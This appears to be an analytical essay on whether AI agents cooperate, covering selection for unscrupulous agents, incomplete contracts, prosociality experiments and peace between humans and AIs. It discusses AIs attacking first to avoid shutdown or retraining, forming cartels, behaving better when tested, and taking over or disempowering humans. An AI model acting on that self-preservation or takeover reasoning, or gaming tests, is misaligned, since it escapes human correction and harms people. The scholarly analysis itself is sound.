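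### Whether selection favours less scrupulous agents

Competition could also remove good dispositions that agents already have. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made a well-known argument of this kind in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Applied to agents in a market, it has four steps:

- Agents vary in how scrupulous they are.
- New agents resemble the agents that came before them.
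- Developers and customers copy the agents that succeed and drop the ones that fail.
- Unscrupulous agents are more likely to succeed.

If all four are true, the population becomes less scrupulous over time, even if nobody wants it to.

Variation seems likely even when most agents run on a few models, because principals give them different instructions. Resemblance between old and new models is weaker than in biology. Developers reuse data and methods, but they can also deliberately remove a trait, as Anthropic did when it left out the training that had led earlier models to lie and form cartels. The third step is hard to dispute in a competitive market.

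Most of the disagreement is therefore about the fourth step. An agent that must obey the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so scruples can be a disadvantage. In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022), simulated agents that could not learn became less self-sacrificing over the generations, because the most generous and courageous were more likely to die before reproducing. The prosocial learners in the experiment by Tennant and colleagues generally earned less than selfish ones. But ruthless agents gained very little in Anthropic's book exchange.

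A small advantage can matter if it lasts. Suppose one agent in ten is unscrupulous, and these agents multiply 5% faster than the rest each time owners replace their agents. They would make up half the population after 45 rounds, which is less than four years if replacement is monthly.

Partner choice could reverse this. If a scrupulous agent earns 95 per deal and an unscrupulous one earns 100, the scrupulous agent earns more overall once its reputation brings it about 5.3% more deals. But potential partners must be able to recognise scrupulous agents and prefer to deal with them. The rule-followers in the learning experiment preferred defectors, and reputation was the weakest of the four mechanisms that Tewolde and colleagues tested.

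Sanctions are the other main response. An expected fine of more than 5 per dishonest deal removes the advantage of dishonesty. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, competition favoured cooperation once agents had a working contract or mediator.

These replies make the selection argument much weaker where institutions are effective. However, premise 4 depends on agents behaving ethically where rules do not reach, and a breach there may bring no fine and no damage to the agent's reputation. Scruples would survive there only if they come with something customers value or if developers keep restoring them. Hendrycks considered reciprocity and similar mechanisms, but doubted that they would protect people once AI systems had little to gain from dealing with humans.

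### Arguments against relying on trained ethics

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that machine ethics is the wrong approach. People disagree about ethics and change their minds over time, so there is no agreed code to install. A machine that could decide for itself what was right might also reach conclusions its makers would find appalling. He proposes building machines that are safe by design and obey the law, confining dangerous systems, and restricting research on general AI.

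His first point describes the lorry problem well, since three defensible codes produced three incompatible plans. But his alternative does not remove the need for ethics in an open market. An agent that only obeys the law has no guidance in cases the law does not cover, and an agent under strict confinement cannot trade with strangers. A model trained on human writing will also pick up some moral dispositions whether or not anyone chooses them. His argument seems stronger as a reason not to make ethics the main safeguard than as a reason to leave it out.

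Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, object that most training treats the world, including other agents, as fixed. Once an agent is in use, people and other agents adapt to it, so the patterns it learned stop holding. In their example, competing booking agents do what their training rewarded and reserve restaurant tables they may not need. Restaurants overbook in response, and diners find empty tables at restaurants that appear full.

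Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a highly capable agent cannot rely on predicting how the others will adapt, because there is no past data on a situation the agent itself creates, and because the others will change their behaviour again if they know it is predicting them. They also argue that an accurate prediction would not give the agent a right to decide for everyone. They use "cooperation" to mean the process by which the parties settle on one of several workable arrangements, which no agent can do alone.

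Trivedi and colleagues' conclusion may be too strong, because some models with conventional training do cooperate. In GovSim, DeepSeek-V3 preserved the lake without any moral reminder, and agents running on Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce in Anthropic's programming experiment. But GovSim keeps the same rules and the same five participants throughout, and the truces were between copies of one model. Trivedi and colleagues accept that cooperation can emerge when partners meet repeatedly and can identify one another, but they expect many real deployments to lack these conditions. They want developers to test agents against others that adapt to them, and know of no existing test that meets all their requirements.

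## What rules leave open and prosocial agents can supply

The agents' own ethics matter for safety only if rules leave important cases uncovered. Economists and lawyers have studied such gaps in contracts between people for decades. In 2026, researchers used that work to argue that rules alone cannot get the best results from AI agents, and to work out how much concern for others the agents would need.

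### Why contracts have gaps

A complete contract would specify what each party must do, and what it gets, in every circumstance that matters. A contract is incomplete if its terms do not distinguish all of these circumstances or cannot be enforced in all of them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly clear agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or a delivery of rotten peas.

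Some gaps in contracts arise because nobody can think of everything, because extra clauses are expensive to write and enforce, or because a court may be unable to verify what both parties know. Other gaps are deliberate. The parties may plan to renegotiate later, when they expect to know more, or one may keep quiet about a risk because mentioning it would reveal something useful to the other.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers of AI systems have the same problem. A designer can get a system's rewards right only for the circumstances he or she has considered. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets without finishing the race.

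When a contract sets stricter terms for what is easy to measure, other parts of the work can get worse. Teachers paid by test results have reason to neglect creative problem-solving, and mechanics paid per repair have reason to recommend unnecessary repairs. A supermarket that fined a haulier for every late lorry might get its tomatoes on time but damaged.

People fill many gaps in contracts with implied terms. Suppose a worker's contract pays only for moving boxes across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it because they expect that breaking it would mean paying for the damage, losing the job or just feeling guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

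Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need to draw on outside norms in a similar way. They do not want designers to build in a fixed list of norms, because the right action depends on the situation. For example, the boxes might contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to those patients.

### A contract that cannot cover effort

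Suppose the agents of two supermarkets, North and East, sign a contract to build a shared forecast of tomato demand. The contract requires each agent to submit sales data, and it is easy to check whether an agent has done so. But no one can verify how carefully an agent has removed errors from its data. Careful work, or high effort, costs an agent's principal 3 and makes the forecast worth 2 more to each supermarket.

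| | East: high effort | East: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| North: high effort | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| North: low effort | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

An agent that chooses high effort gives up 3 and gets back 2, so its principal loses 1 whatever the other agent does. Two self-interested agents therefore both choose low effort, and total welfare is 0 when it could have been 2.

Now suppose each agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times welfare. High effort lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises welfare by 1, so it changes the agent's objective by λ − 1. The agent is indifferent between the two choices when λ equals 1 and prefers high effort when λ is greater than 1.

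In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) study the smallest λ at which a best outcome becomes an equilibrium. They find it by dividing an agent's gain from deviating by the group's loss. In the lorry game, a defector gains 2 and welfare falls from 6 to 5, so the smallest λ is 2. This matches the earlier result that an agent cooperates if it gives the other party's payoff a weight of two thirds. The numbers differ because welfare includes the agent's own payoff, so λ is equivalent to a weight of λ/(1 + λ) on the other party's payoff.

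In some games, no λ is large enough. Apt and Schäfer prove this for a version of the tragedy of the commons, and the token experiment by Ostrom and colleagues helps explain why. When the group's total is at its best level, 36 tokens, a player with an average holding who adds a tenth of a token gains about 0.79, while the group loses only 0.0025. λ would have to be above 300 to prevent this, and even higher to prevent smaller additions.

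A modest λ can still give the group most of the possible gain. If all eight players had a λ of 1 and could divide their tokens, the equilibrium total would fall from 64 tokens to about 46. The group would then get 92% of the maximum gain, compared with 40% if everyone were selfish.

### The cooperation gap theorem

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of example into a general result in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. They call each possible situation a state of the world and group the states into cells. A rule can vary between cells but must treat all the states within a cell alike. For instance, the forecasting contract might have separate clauses for rail strikes and ordinary weeks, but no way to distinguish ordinary weeks with clean data from those with messy data.

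For any set of rules, the cooperation gap is the average of

best possible welfare − welfare in the best equilibrium among self-interested agents,

taken over all states according to their probability. The theorem is that this gap is above zero for every set of rules the designer could choose, provided that a condition called strict incontractibility holds.

The condition is that, under any of those rules, there is some chance of a state in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. In such a state, even the best equilibrium is worse than the best outcome. Since no equilibrium can be better than the best outcome in any other state, the average shortfall is positive.

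This argument is valid, but its condition already contains most of the conclusion. Its practical importance depends on how often real agreements meet the condition and how much they lose when they do.

A contract that cannot tell states apart does not necessarily leave a gap. Suppose that in quiet weeks high effort is worth only 1 to each supermarket, so low effort is best. If effort were visible, the contract could require each supermarket to pay the other 1.5 whenever the other exerted high effort. An agent would then gain 0.5 from high effort in normal weeks and lose 0.5 from it in quiet ones, so both agents would choose correctly every week under the same contract.

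The gap in the original example arises because effort is hidden. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues prove that the condition holds when the evidence available to a rule is the same whether or not an agent cooperated. Any payment is then also the same, so it cannot affect the agent's choice. They also prove that the condition holds when an agent's gain from defecting exceeds any penalty the rules can impose.

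They also claim that better rules cannot make the gap arbitrarily small. Their lower bound is the probability of the least likely state multiplied by the smallest loss from any outcome that is not the best. This follows from their assumptions, because every set of rules fails in at least one state, and the loss there is at least that smallest loss.

In the forecasting example, there is only one state and the smallest loss is 1, so the bound is 1. The actual gap is 2. If the effort problem arose in one week in fifty and the rules worked perfectly otherwise, the average gap would be 0.04 and the bound at most 0.02.

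The bound also requires that the number of states is finite and that agents do not randomise. With infinitely many states, there may be no smallest probability above zero. Agents that randomise could reach the best outcome most of the time, so their average loss could be smaller than the smallest loss from a single wrong outcome.

The abstract of the May 2026 preprint of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* claimed that "no realistic mechanism" can eliminate the loss. The conference abstract has "no common mechanism" instead. The change seems sensible, because the proofs cover particular kinds of limited rules and do not show that all realistic rules are limited in these ways.

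### When better rules would be enough

If effort under the forecasting contract were perfectly observable, a charge above 1 for low effort would remove the gap. If an inspector caught low effort only occasionally, a large enough charge would still work, provided the agent's principal could pay it. No charge, however large, would work without any evidence of effort.

The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole have argued that parties can sometimes avoid the problem of circumstances they can't describe. If the parties can forecast their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, under some further conditions they can write a contract about payoffs instead. Other economists doubt that people can make such commitments or handle the complexity, and Huang and colleagues share these doubts.

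Repeated dealing could also sustain high effort. North might be able to tell from the forecasts that East's agent is being careless, even if it couldn't prove this in court. It could then use tit-for-tat, which sustained cooperation in the lorry game. With these payoffs, this works only if the chance of another round is above one half. Tit-for-tat does not help strangers who meet once, or partners who cannot judge each other's work.

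Prosocial agents also need information. Huang and colleagues prove that a high enough λ makes the best outcome an equilibrium, but they assume the agents know enough to identify that outcome. A high-λ agent that mistook a quiet week for a normal one would waste effort. Similarly, a robot that cares about its owner's welfare still has to find out how much the vase matters.

### What happened when agents wrote contracts

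Huang and colleagues tested five models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. In 27,000 short games, two agents played either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other agent cooperates too, but risky if it might not. One version of each game also let agents choose high or low effort, but contracts could not refer to that choice.

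In the first of three contract settings, the agents had no contract. In the second, they negotiated a written agreement that nobody enforced. In the third, another model turned their agreement into a program that could fine an agent, change its action or transfer points. Some agents were told to maximise their own payoff, others were told to maximise the group's total, and the rest received neither instruction.

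The table shows the percentage of hidden-effort games that reached the best possible total, averaged over the five models.

| Game | Contract | Selfish agents | No added instruction | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | None | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Written only | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Enforced | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |
| Stag hunt | None | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |
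| Stag hunt | Written only | 16.7 | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Stag hunt | Enforced | 32.1 | 82.4 | 97.7 |

With enforced contracts, the prosocial agents' lead over selfish ones was 60 percentage points or more in both games. In the versions without an effort choice, the lead was 16 points and not statistically significant. Selfish agents under enforced contracts cooperated in 82% of prisoner's dilemmas and 98% of stag hunts, but often with low effort, because the contract could not enforce effort.

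The middle column suggests a less pessimistic conclusion. Agents with no added instruction usually chose high effort once they had an agreement, even an unenforced one that could not mention effort. They may have treated effort as an implied term, as the worker did with the vase. The prompts also told them to honour their commitment, which probably helped. With a simple agreement, these agents came close to the results of agents given explicit prosocial instructions.

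The percentages also make the loss in earnings look larger than it was, because any result short of the best counts as a failure. Selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% as much as prosocial agents without one in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87% as much in the stag hunt.

The theorem accounts for only a small part of this shortfall. If a contract enforces cooperation in these games, there is an equilibrium in which only one agent works hard. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 24 more in total than mutual defection, with high effort in both cases. By the paper's payoff table, this equilibrium loses only 1 of the 24. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from agents that wrote poor contracts or failed to reach the best available equilibrium.

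A second experiment put five agents on a shared lake for up to 12 months, as in GovSim, and varied the number of prosocial agents from zero to five. Averaged over all contract settings, replacing all five selfish agents with prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons, out of a sustainable maximum of 600 when fish stocks grew back at a steady rate. The fish stock also lasted about four months longer.

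Contracts helped less. With steady regrowth, a written agreement raised the total catch by about 32 tons, while an enforced one lowered it by about 28. The lake lasted 8.3 months on average when agents had an enforced contract, compared with 6.2 for selfish agents without one, but agents often set limits far below what the lake could support. One group allowed each agent 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75 tons. When a contract was provably wasteful, agents renegotiated it in only 12% of the rounds.

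Missing information does not seem to explain the prosocial advantage here. With steady regrowth, a contract can state the sustainable catch of 10 tons each, so missing information should matter more when regrowth varies at random. But in the random version, five prosocial agents raised the catch by 109 tons, slightly less than the average across the steady and random versions.

A simpler explanation is that the prompt gave all five agents the same goal. It specified that a prosocial agent catching 10 tons while the others caught 40 would earn a reward of 50. The experiment therefore shows how useful a shared goal is, but not that principals with competing interests would give their agents one.

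Huang and colleagues also estimated λ from how the models played the simple games with no contract or added instruction. GPT-4o had a λ of about 4 or more, GPT-5.4 had 0.11, and the other three had 0. On these estimates, only GPT-4o would choose high effort in the forecasting example. But the good results with unenforced agreements suggest that a model's λ is not fixed and may depend on whether it has made a promise.

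### Exploitation and the problem of proof

If both forecasting agents have a λ above 1, each supermarket earns 1 instead of 0, so neither makes a sacrifice. If only one agent is prosocial, it still chooses high effort because this raises the total from 0 to 1, but its own principal loses 1 and the other gains 2. A principal who expects to meet selfish agents would therefore do better with a selfish agent.

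Huang and colleagues accept that even one defector can ruin a cooperative group. As a remedy, they propose that an agent could inspect another agent's code to verify that it is prosocial before dealing with it or admitting it to a group. The simplest test would be to look for a prosocial instruction in the other agent's prompt.

A prompt is weak evidence of how an agent will behave, because an operator can display one prompt and run another, and a model may not follow the prompt it has. Inspecting the model itself is harder, since its dispositions are spread across billions of parameters that nobody can yet interpret reliably.

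Testing behaviour has a different weakness, which is that an agent could behave better when it knows it is being tested than it would in the market. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect for enforcement in a small experiment with Grok 4.1 Fast. They gave agents the same contract but told them different things about enforcement. In simple games without an effort choice, agents broke the contract 4% of the time when they expected enforcement and 27% when they did not.

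Costly signals might help. An employer can learn something from a qualification if less able applicants find it much harder to obtain. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a robot's willingness to ask for human guidance could be a similar signal, because a misaligned robot loses more of what it wants when people correct it. But they point out that a misaligned robot could cheat by asking only about matters on which it already agrees with people.

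An agent can also limit its losses by making its concern for others conditional. It could start with small projects and work hard only for partners that have worked hard before. This would protect its principal without the agent needing access to a partner's code, but the agent would need to recognise good work and keep track of partners that change their names.

### When concern for the total makes things worse

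Prosocial agents can do worse than selfish ones in congestion games, where a road or server gets slower as more agents use it. Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Caragiannis and others that altruism can be harmful in such games.

Suppose a lorry from North is on a slow road that takes 5 hours, and a lorry from East is on a fast road that takes 2 hours if one lorry uses it, or 4 hours each if two do. North's lorry could switch to the fast road, and East's could switch to a third road that takes 3 hours. They now spend 7 hours in total, but would spend 5 if both switched.

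A selfish agent for North switches to the fast road, which cuts its own journey from 5 hours to 4. East's agent then moves to the third road to save an hour, which produces the best outcome. But North's first move temporarily raises the total from 7 hours to 8. If North's agent has a λ above 1 and expects East's agent to stay where it is, it remains on the slow road. East's agent has no reason to move first, so their consideration for each other keeps them from reaching the best outcome.

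Huang and colleagues reply that congestion games are not social dilemmas, because no action is always the cooperative one. They also prove that if a best outcome is already an equilibrium, it remains one when the same λ is added to every agent. Both points are correct, but the example shows that a high λ can also add a worse equilibrium. The two agents could escape it by agreeing to switch together, but they would need a protocol as well as good intentions.

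A different problem arises when the measure of welfare excludes some of the people affected. Apt and Schäfer note that when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, total profit is highest at a price above the equilibrium price. Agents that care about one another's profits would move towards that higher price, and buyers would pay more.

The two canneries from earlier had the same payoffs as the agents in the lorry game. When they were selfish, they needed a good chance of meeting again to sustain their cartel. If each has a λ above 2 and counts only the canneries' profits, they can sustain it even if they meet just once, so in this case prosocial agents would be better at colluding than selfish ones.

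Counting the shoppers changes the result. If high prices earn the canneries 6 between them but cost shoppers 5, total welfare is 1, compared with 2 in the price war. But the canneries' agents would have to estimate the harm to people who have no agent in the market, and their principals would prefer a low estimate. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that maximising a total can be unfair, but the issue doesn't arise in their experiments because the outcome with the highest total is also fair and best for each agent.

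Some of the same researchers have also made the opposite case. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Huang, Truong and colleagues argue that well-aligned agents do not form a cooperative society without institutions for the group. They also want people to have a say in which values those institutions contain, for as long as people bear the consequences. In the tomato market, shoppers would have some influence over what the canneries' agents count as welfare.

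## Peace between unequal parties

Shoppers can influence the canneries' agents only while somebody needs their money, votes or consent. Most of the games so far gave the parties equal power, so each could punish the other for defecting. But an order can also last because its weakest members cannot disturb it. If AI systems become much more capable than people, all of humanity could be in that position, and rules that keep the peace among AIs might not protect humans.

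### Hanson's case for shared law

Robin Hanson is more optimistic. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), he argues that people worry too much about whether future AIs will share human values. People already keep the peace with foreigners through trade, contracts, law and treaties. These methods work between parties with different values, as long as each knows what behaviour to expect and they can translate each other's languages. His argument has four steps:

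1. Capable AIs with different goals will need law to keep the peace among themselves.
2. If people and AIs live under the same institutions, the law that protects an AI's property also protects a person's.
3. AIs that broke this law to rob people would weaken the contracts and property rights they rely on themselves.
4. Sharing law with AIs therefore matters more than sharing values with them.

Property matters because people may lose their value as workers. When cars replaced horses, most horses could not earn their keep. A person in that position could live on savings. Hanson reasons that because interest rates have long been high, modest savings could support many descendants, even among much richer neighbours, if property rights are secure.

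In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes retirement and bequest contracts, under which older generations save for later and pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. If courts enforce such contracts for long enough, future AIs should hesitate to break them, for fear of unravelling the contracts that hold their own society together. He accepts that this could fail in some scenarios, but thinks it is easier and safer than trying to prove that every future AI will have good values.

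Pensioners already live this way, since few could defend their savings by force against younger people. But pensioners can vote, and the young expect to grow old themselves. No AI expects to become human, so AIs would have less reason to protect people's savings, and much more depends on the third step.

The second step isn't guaranteed either. AIs might settle their disputes in private systems too fast or complex for people to use, and leave human courts to decide human cases. Breaking a contract with a person would then do little damage to contracts between AIs. Hanson advises preventing this separation. He wants people and AIs to live among each other and form alliances that include both, under institutions that treat them as similarly as possible.

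### Many powers that check one another

An AI stronger than everybody else combined does not need law, so Hanson's first step requires that no such AI exists. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* for preventing one by having different parties deploy many advanced AIs at the same time for many different purposes, so that none can dominate and most do best by cooperating.

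They describe civilisation as a superintelligence that already exists, made up of people, companies and machines that make requests of one another. It has no single goal, but people usually agree to an exchange only if they expect to gain, so voluntary exchange tends, imperfectly, to make some people better off without making others worse off. Companies and states are far more capable than any individual, and civilisation has largely survived them.

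The main alternative is to give one dominant AI the right goals. Peterson and colleagues object that its designers would first have to settle what people really want, which philosophers have disagreed about for thousands of years. Even if the designers succeeded, they would have created a benevolent dictator.

Checks between AIs require computers that are hard to break into, because an AI that can take over the machines enforcing a rule can ignore the rule. Peterson and colleagues think that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques for decades, but that replacing insecure systems worth trillions of dollars is very difficult. The intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests that much of this work remained to be done.

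They also agree with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that one AI is more likely to pull ahead suddenly than many are to rise gradually. They answer that anyone able to control the first such system's goals could instead spread the technology widely. This seems too hopeful, because a developer that can control its own system may still be unable to arrange a simultaneous release with its rivals. Peterson and colleagues describe this problem for defences against nanotechnology weapons, where each side might strike first for fear that the other will, and they see no simple answer.

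### When taking from the weak pays

Suppose many AIs exist and none can dominate. One of them wants a field that belongs to a farmer. The field is worth 100 to the AI, taking it by force would cost 5, and trading with the farmer would bring in 20. If only these two parties are involved, the AI gains more by taking the field than by trading.

Law changes this by committing a large group to defend whoever is attacked. If the AI attacks the farmer, it has to fight the group too. The farmer's safety then depends on whether members holding most of the group's power could agree to exclude humans from this protection.

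Such an agreement faces two obstacles, neither of which requires AIs to be kind. The first is that plotting is risky, because the plotters have to approach many others before they have a majority, and anyone they approach can report them.

The second is the precedent. Suppose people own 1% of all wealth and AIs own the rest in equal shares. If the AIs took people's share, each would become about 1% richer but would also learn that majorities sometimes rob minorities. If that precedent adds more than one percentage point to an AI's chance of later losing everything, a purely selfish AI should refuse to take part. If people owned 20%, the added risk would have to exceed 20 points, so in this respect people are safer when they have less to take.

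But an obvious line between humans and AIs weakens both protections. If every AI expects only humans to be robbed, none has much reason to fear being next. Each can also expect the others to join in, which reduces the need for risky plotting. This is a good reason to follow Hanson's advice about mixed alliances and shared institutions. Plotting would also be easier if a few AIs held most of the power, or if most AIs ran on the same model and could predict one another's answers.

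We can't tell from human history how well law alone protects weak groups from stronger ones. Most people would not rob a helpless minority even if they could do it safely, and this may be part of why such robberies are fairly rare. AIs might lack that reluctance.

### Two historical expropriations

The history of the Portuguese Inquisition supports Hanson's third step. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a historian's account of how the Inquisition seized the assets of its victims, many of them merchants from families of Jewish origin. Foreign merchants who had lent to a prisoner could not get their money back, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. The seizures hurt the country's trade well beyond the group the Inquisition had singled out.

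The United States took land from Native Americans without a similar collapse. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court refused to recognise titles that private buyers had obtained directly from tribes. This left the federal government as the only lawful buyer, which weakened the tribes' bargaining position. After an 1887 act divided up reservations and opened much of the land to settlers, Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to about 48 million by 1934. Meanwhile, settlers continued to buy land and enforce contracts among themselves.

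The difference seems to be how the victims were connected to everyone else. The Portuguese merchants owed money to people outside their group, so their creditors lost too. By 1887, few settlers depended on credit from Native Americans, and the law clearly separated the two groups. This suggests that Hanson's third step holds when the strong do business that depends on the weak, but can fail otherwise.

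The American case also shows that the strong may not need to break the law if they can write it. A reader commenting on *Chalmers Reply #2* imagines 100 trillion AIs outvoting 10 billion humans to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. The AIs would subsidise oxygen for people already alive, but anyone born later would have to buy it at the market price. The reader also points out that high inflation could wipe out people's savings without anyone taking them.

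### What exchange did for orangutans

Voluntary exchange can also harm those who take no part in it. When a company clears a forest and sells the timber, the company and its customers may both gain, but the orangutans that lived there lose their habitat and have no say in the deal. If humans become as marginal among AIs as orangutans are among humans, trade between AIs could harm humans in the same way.

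One reply is that orangutans never legally owned their forests and can't sue. People start with property, courts and control of the legislature, so the comparison fits only if people lose these first.

However, people could also lose through trades they agree to. People make predictable mistakes, and an AI that understood these mistakes could offer someone many deals that they would freely accept and later regret. In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, people with weaker agents got worse prices but rated their deals about as fair as people with stronger agents did. To forbid harmful deals, lawmakers would have to know which deals are good for people, which brings back the question about human values that Hanson and Peterson and colleagues hoped to avoid.

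Consumer law offers a partial solution. Cooling-off periods and bans on certain contract terms protect buyers without requiring a complete theory of what is good for them. But regulators would have to keep up with sellers far more capable than themselves, and would probably need help from AIs they could trust.

### A model of war and trade between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein ask what would make peace worthwhile for both humans and AIs. They treat the two sides as players in a game, where each can either leave the other alone or attack it, which means trying to disempower it permanently. For humans, attacking includes shutting down or retraining an AI. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff.

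| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A developer and an AI with different goals face a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. The payoffs reflect current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. The developer gains by replacing the AI, and the state would back the developer if the AI resisted. An AI that expects this has reason to attack first.

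Some obvious remedies do not help. Threatening to punish an AI adds little if it already expects to be shut down. A promise never to shut it down is hard to believe, because humans would lose about as much by keeping it as the AI would gain. A contract not to attack is unenforceable, since no court would remain to enforce it after a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without enforcement, this trade has the same payoffs as the lorry game, and both sides cheat. If a court makes a party that cheats pay damages, cheating an honest partner is worth 2 instead of 5, so both sides do better by keeping the contract and getting 3 each. AIs would also need property rights, so that nobody could take their earnings, and the right to sue for damage, so that nobody could bargain by threatening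 to destroy them.

Each party earns 3 from a trade, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the parties can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001. If both expect to trade at least that many times, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

Salib and Goldstein leave out any preference for earlier payoffs and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the preference is weak. If each trade has a chance *p* of leading to another, the expected total is 3/(1 − *p*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *p* is above 0.9994. The yearly risk that trade will end must therefore be below about 20% with one trade a day, or below 0.06% with one trade a year. So the case for peace is strongest when trade is frequent and valuable compared with what an attacker could seize. The model also keeps the prize for attacking fixed, although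 years of trade would leave both sides with more to seize.

Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, so each side has to trust the other. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each, a side should choose peace when it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the other will do the same. If trade is worth only 5,001, that side has to be 99.9% sure. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights would help by showing them that humans intend to cooperate.

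There is evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These studies are encouraging, but they concern humans, whose differences in power are small compared with those considered in this section.

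Peace between unequal sides can also be a poor deal for the weaker one. In another example by Salib and Goldstein, a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources, and the winner would take the rest. If each side had an even chance of winning, each would expect 40% from war, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each more than 40%. If the AIs had a 95% chance of winning, they would expect 76% from war and humans would expect 4%. Both would still prefer peace, but humans might accept a settlement that left them with 5%.

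### What the model needs from courts and human workers

The model works only if courts will enforce a contract against either side. Salib and Goldstein expect judges, police and soldiers to follow the law by default, which is reasonable while those officials are human and AIs have roughly human ability. They do not claim that rights would restrain an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing. In that case, they write, humans would die whether or not AIs had rights.

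Contract rights could help a weaker AI reach that point by letting it earn money and buy computing power. Salib and Goldstein therefore advise against giving AIs rights to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities private. They would also make AIs' other rights conditional on not using their wealth to become more dangerous. Enforcing these conditions would require good knowledge of what AIs were doing.

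In the model, peace also requires people to have something to sell. Land and machines would be enough at first, but that trade would stop once the AIs had bought what they wanted, and peace would then depend on people selling their labor.

Salib and Goldstein think such work could keep its value even if AIs were better at every task, because of comparative advantage. In their example, Alice earns $1,000 an hour as a lawyer and could do her taxes in half an hour. She still pays a slower accountant $300 to do them, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI might similarly pay people to maintain its servers so it could use its computing power for something more valuable.

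This works only if the AI is short of something human workers use little of, such as AI chips. It would not work if the AI were short of energy, because people need energy too. An AI that used energy more efficiently than human workers would rather have their energy for itself.

Comparative advantage also does not ensure a living wage. If a job would take an AI $500 of computing time, the AI could pay a person nearly $500 to do it instead. If cheaper chips cut that cost to $2, the AI would pay at most $2, and the worker could end up like Hanson's horses. Peterson and colleagues expect that human skills may have little or no economic value once AIs fully surpass people. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if this happened and humans had nothing else to offer.

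### Losing influence with no rule broken

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even without war or theft, people could lose control of their societies through many small, lawful changes, even if no AI ever sought power.

They argue that societies serve people's interests for two reasons. People deliberately influence governments and companies by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also need people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and this dependence helped bring about public education and wider political rights.

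If AIs can do the same work more cheaply, a supermarket that keeps its human purchasing staff will lose business to one that replaces them. As people earn less in wages, they have less influence as shoppers. A state that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to listen to voters. The companies can also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect human jobs.

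Culture could change as well. Ideas that badly harmed the people who held them have tended to die out along with their communities. If AIs create and spread most ideas, a harmful one could last without human believers.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain comfortable but have little say over what the economy produces. In the more severe one, AIs outbid them for land, energy and materials until they cannot afford necessities. Suppose food takes a fifth of a family's income, and its price rises by 10% a year while the family's income grows by 3%. Food will take the whole income after about 25 years, even if nobody steals anything or breaks a contract. The savings Hanson describes would protect the family only if they grew about as fast as the price of food.

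*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. This assumption needs defending, because households without wages would buy less from the companies that develop AI, and voters might restrict it while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues respond to the second point that political resistance would have to overcome companies that were growing steadily richer. They don't show that the companies would win, but no law of economics rules this out.

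### Replies, and what each would require

People could own a share of the AI economy instead of earning wages from it. Peterson and colleagues suggest gradually giving everyone tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, since returns on capital should be very high when growth is fast. The law would have to protect these rights for as long as people needed them, and stop people from selling them too cheaply at the start, perhaps to an AI that knew what the rights were worth.

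Governments could instead slow the replacement of human workers and decision-makers. They would have to act together, because a country or company that kept people in charge might fall behind one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

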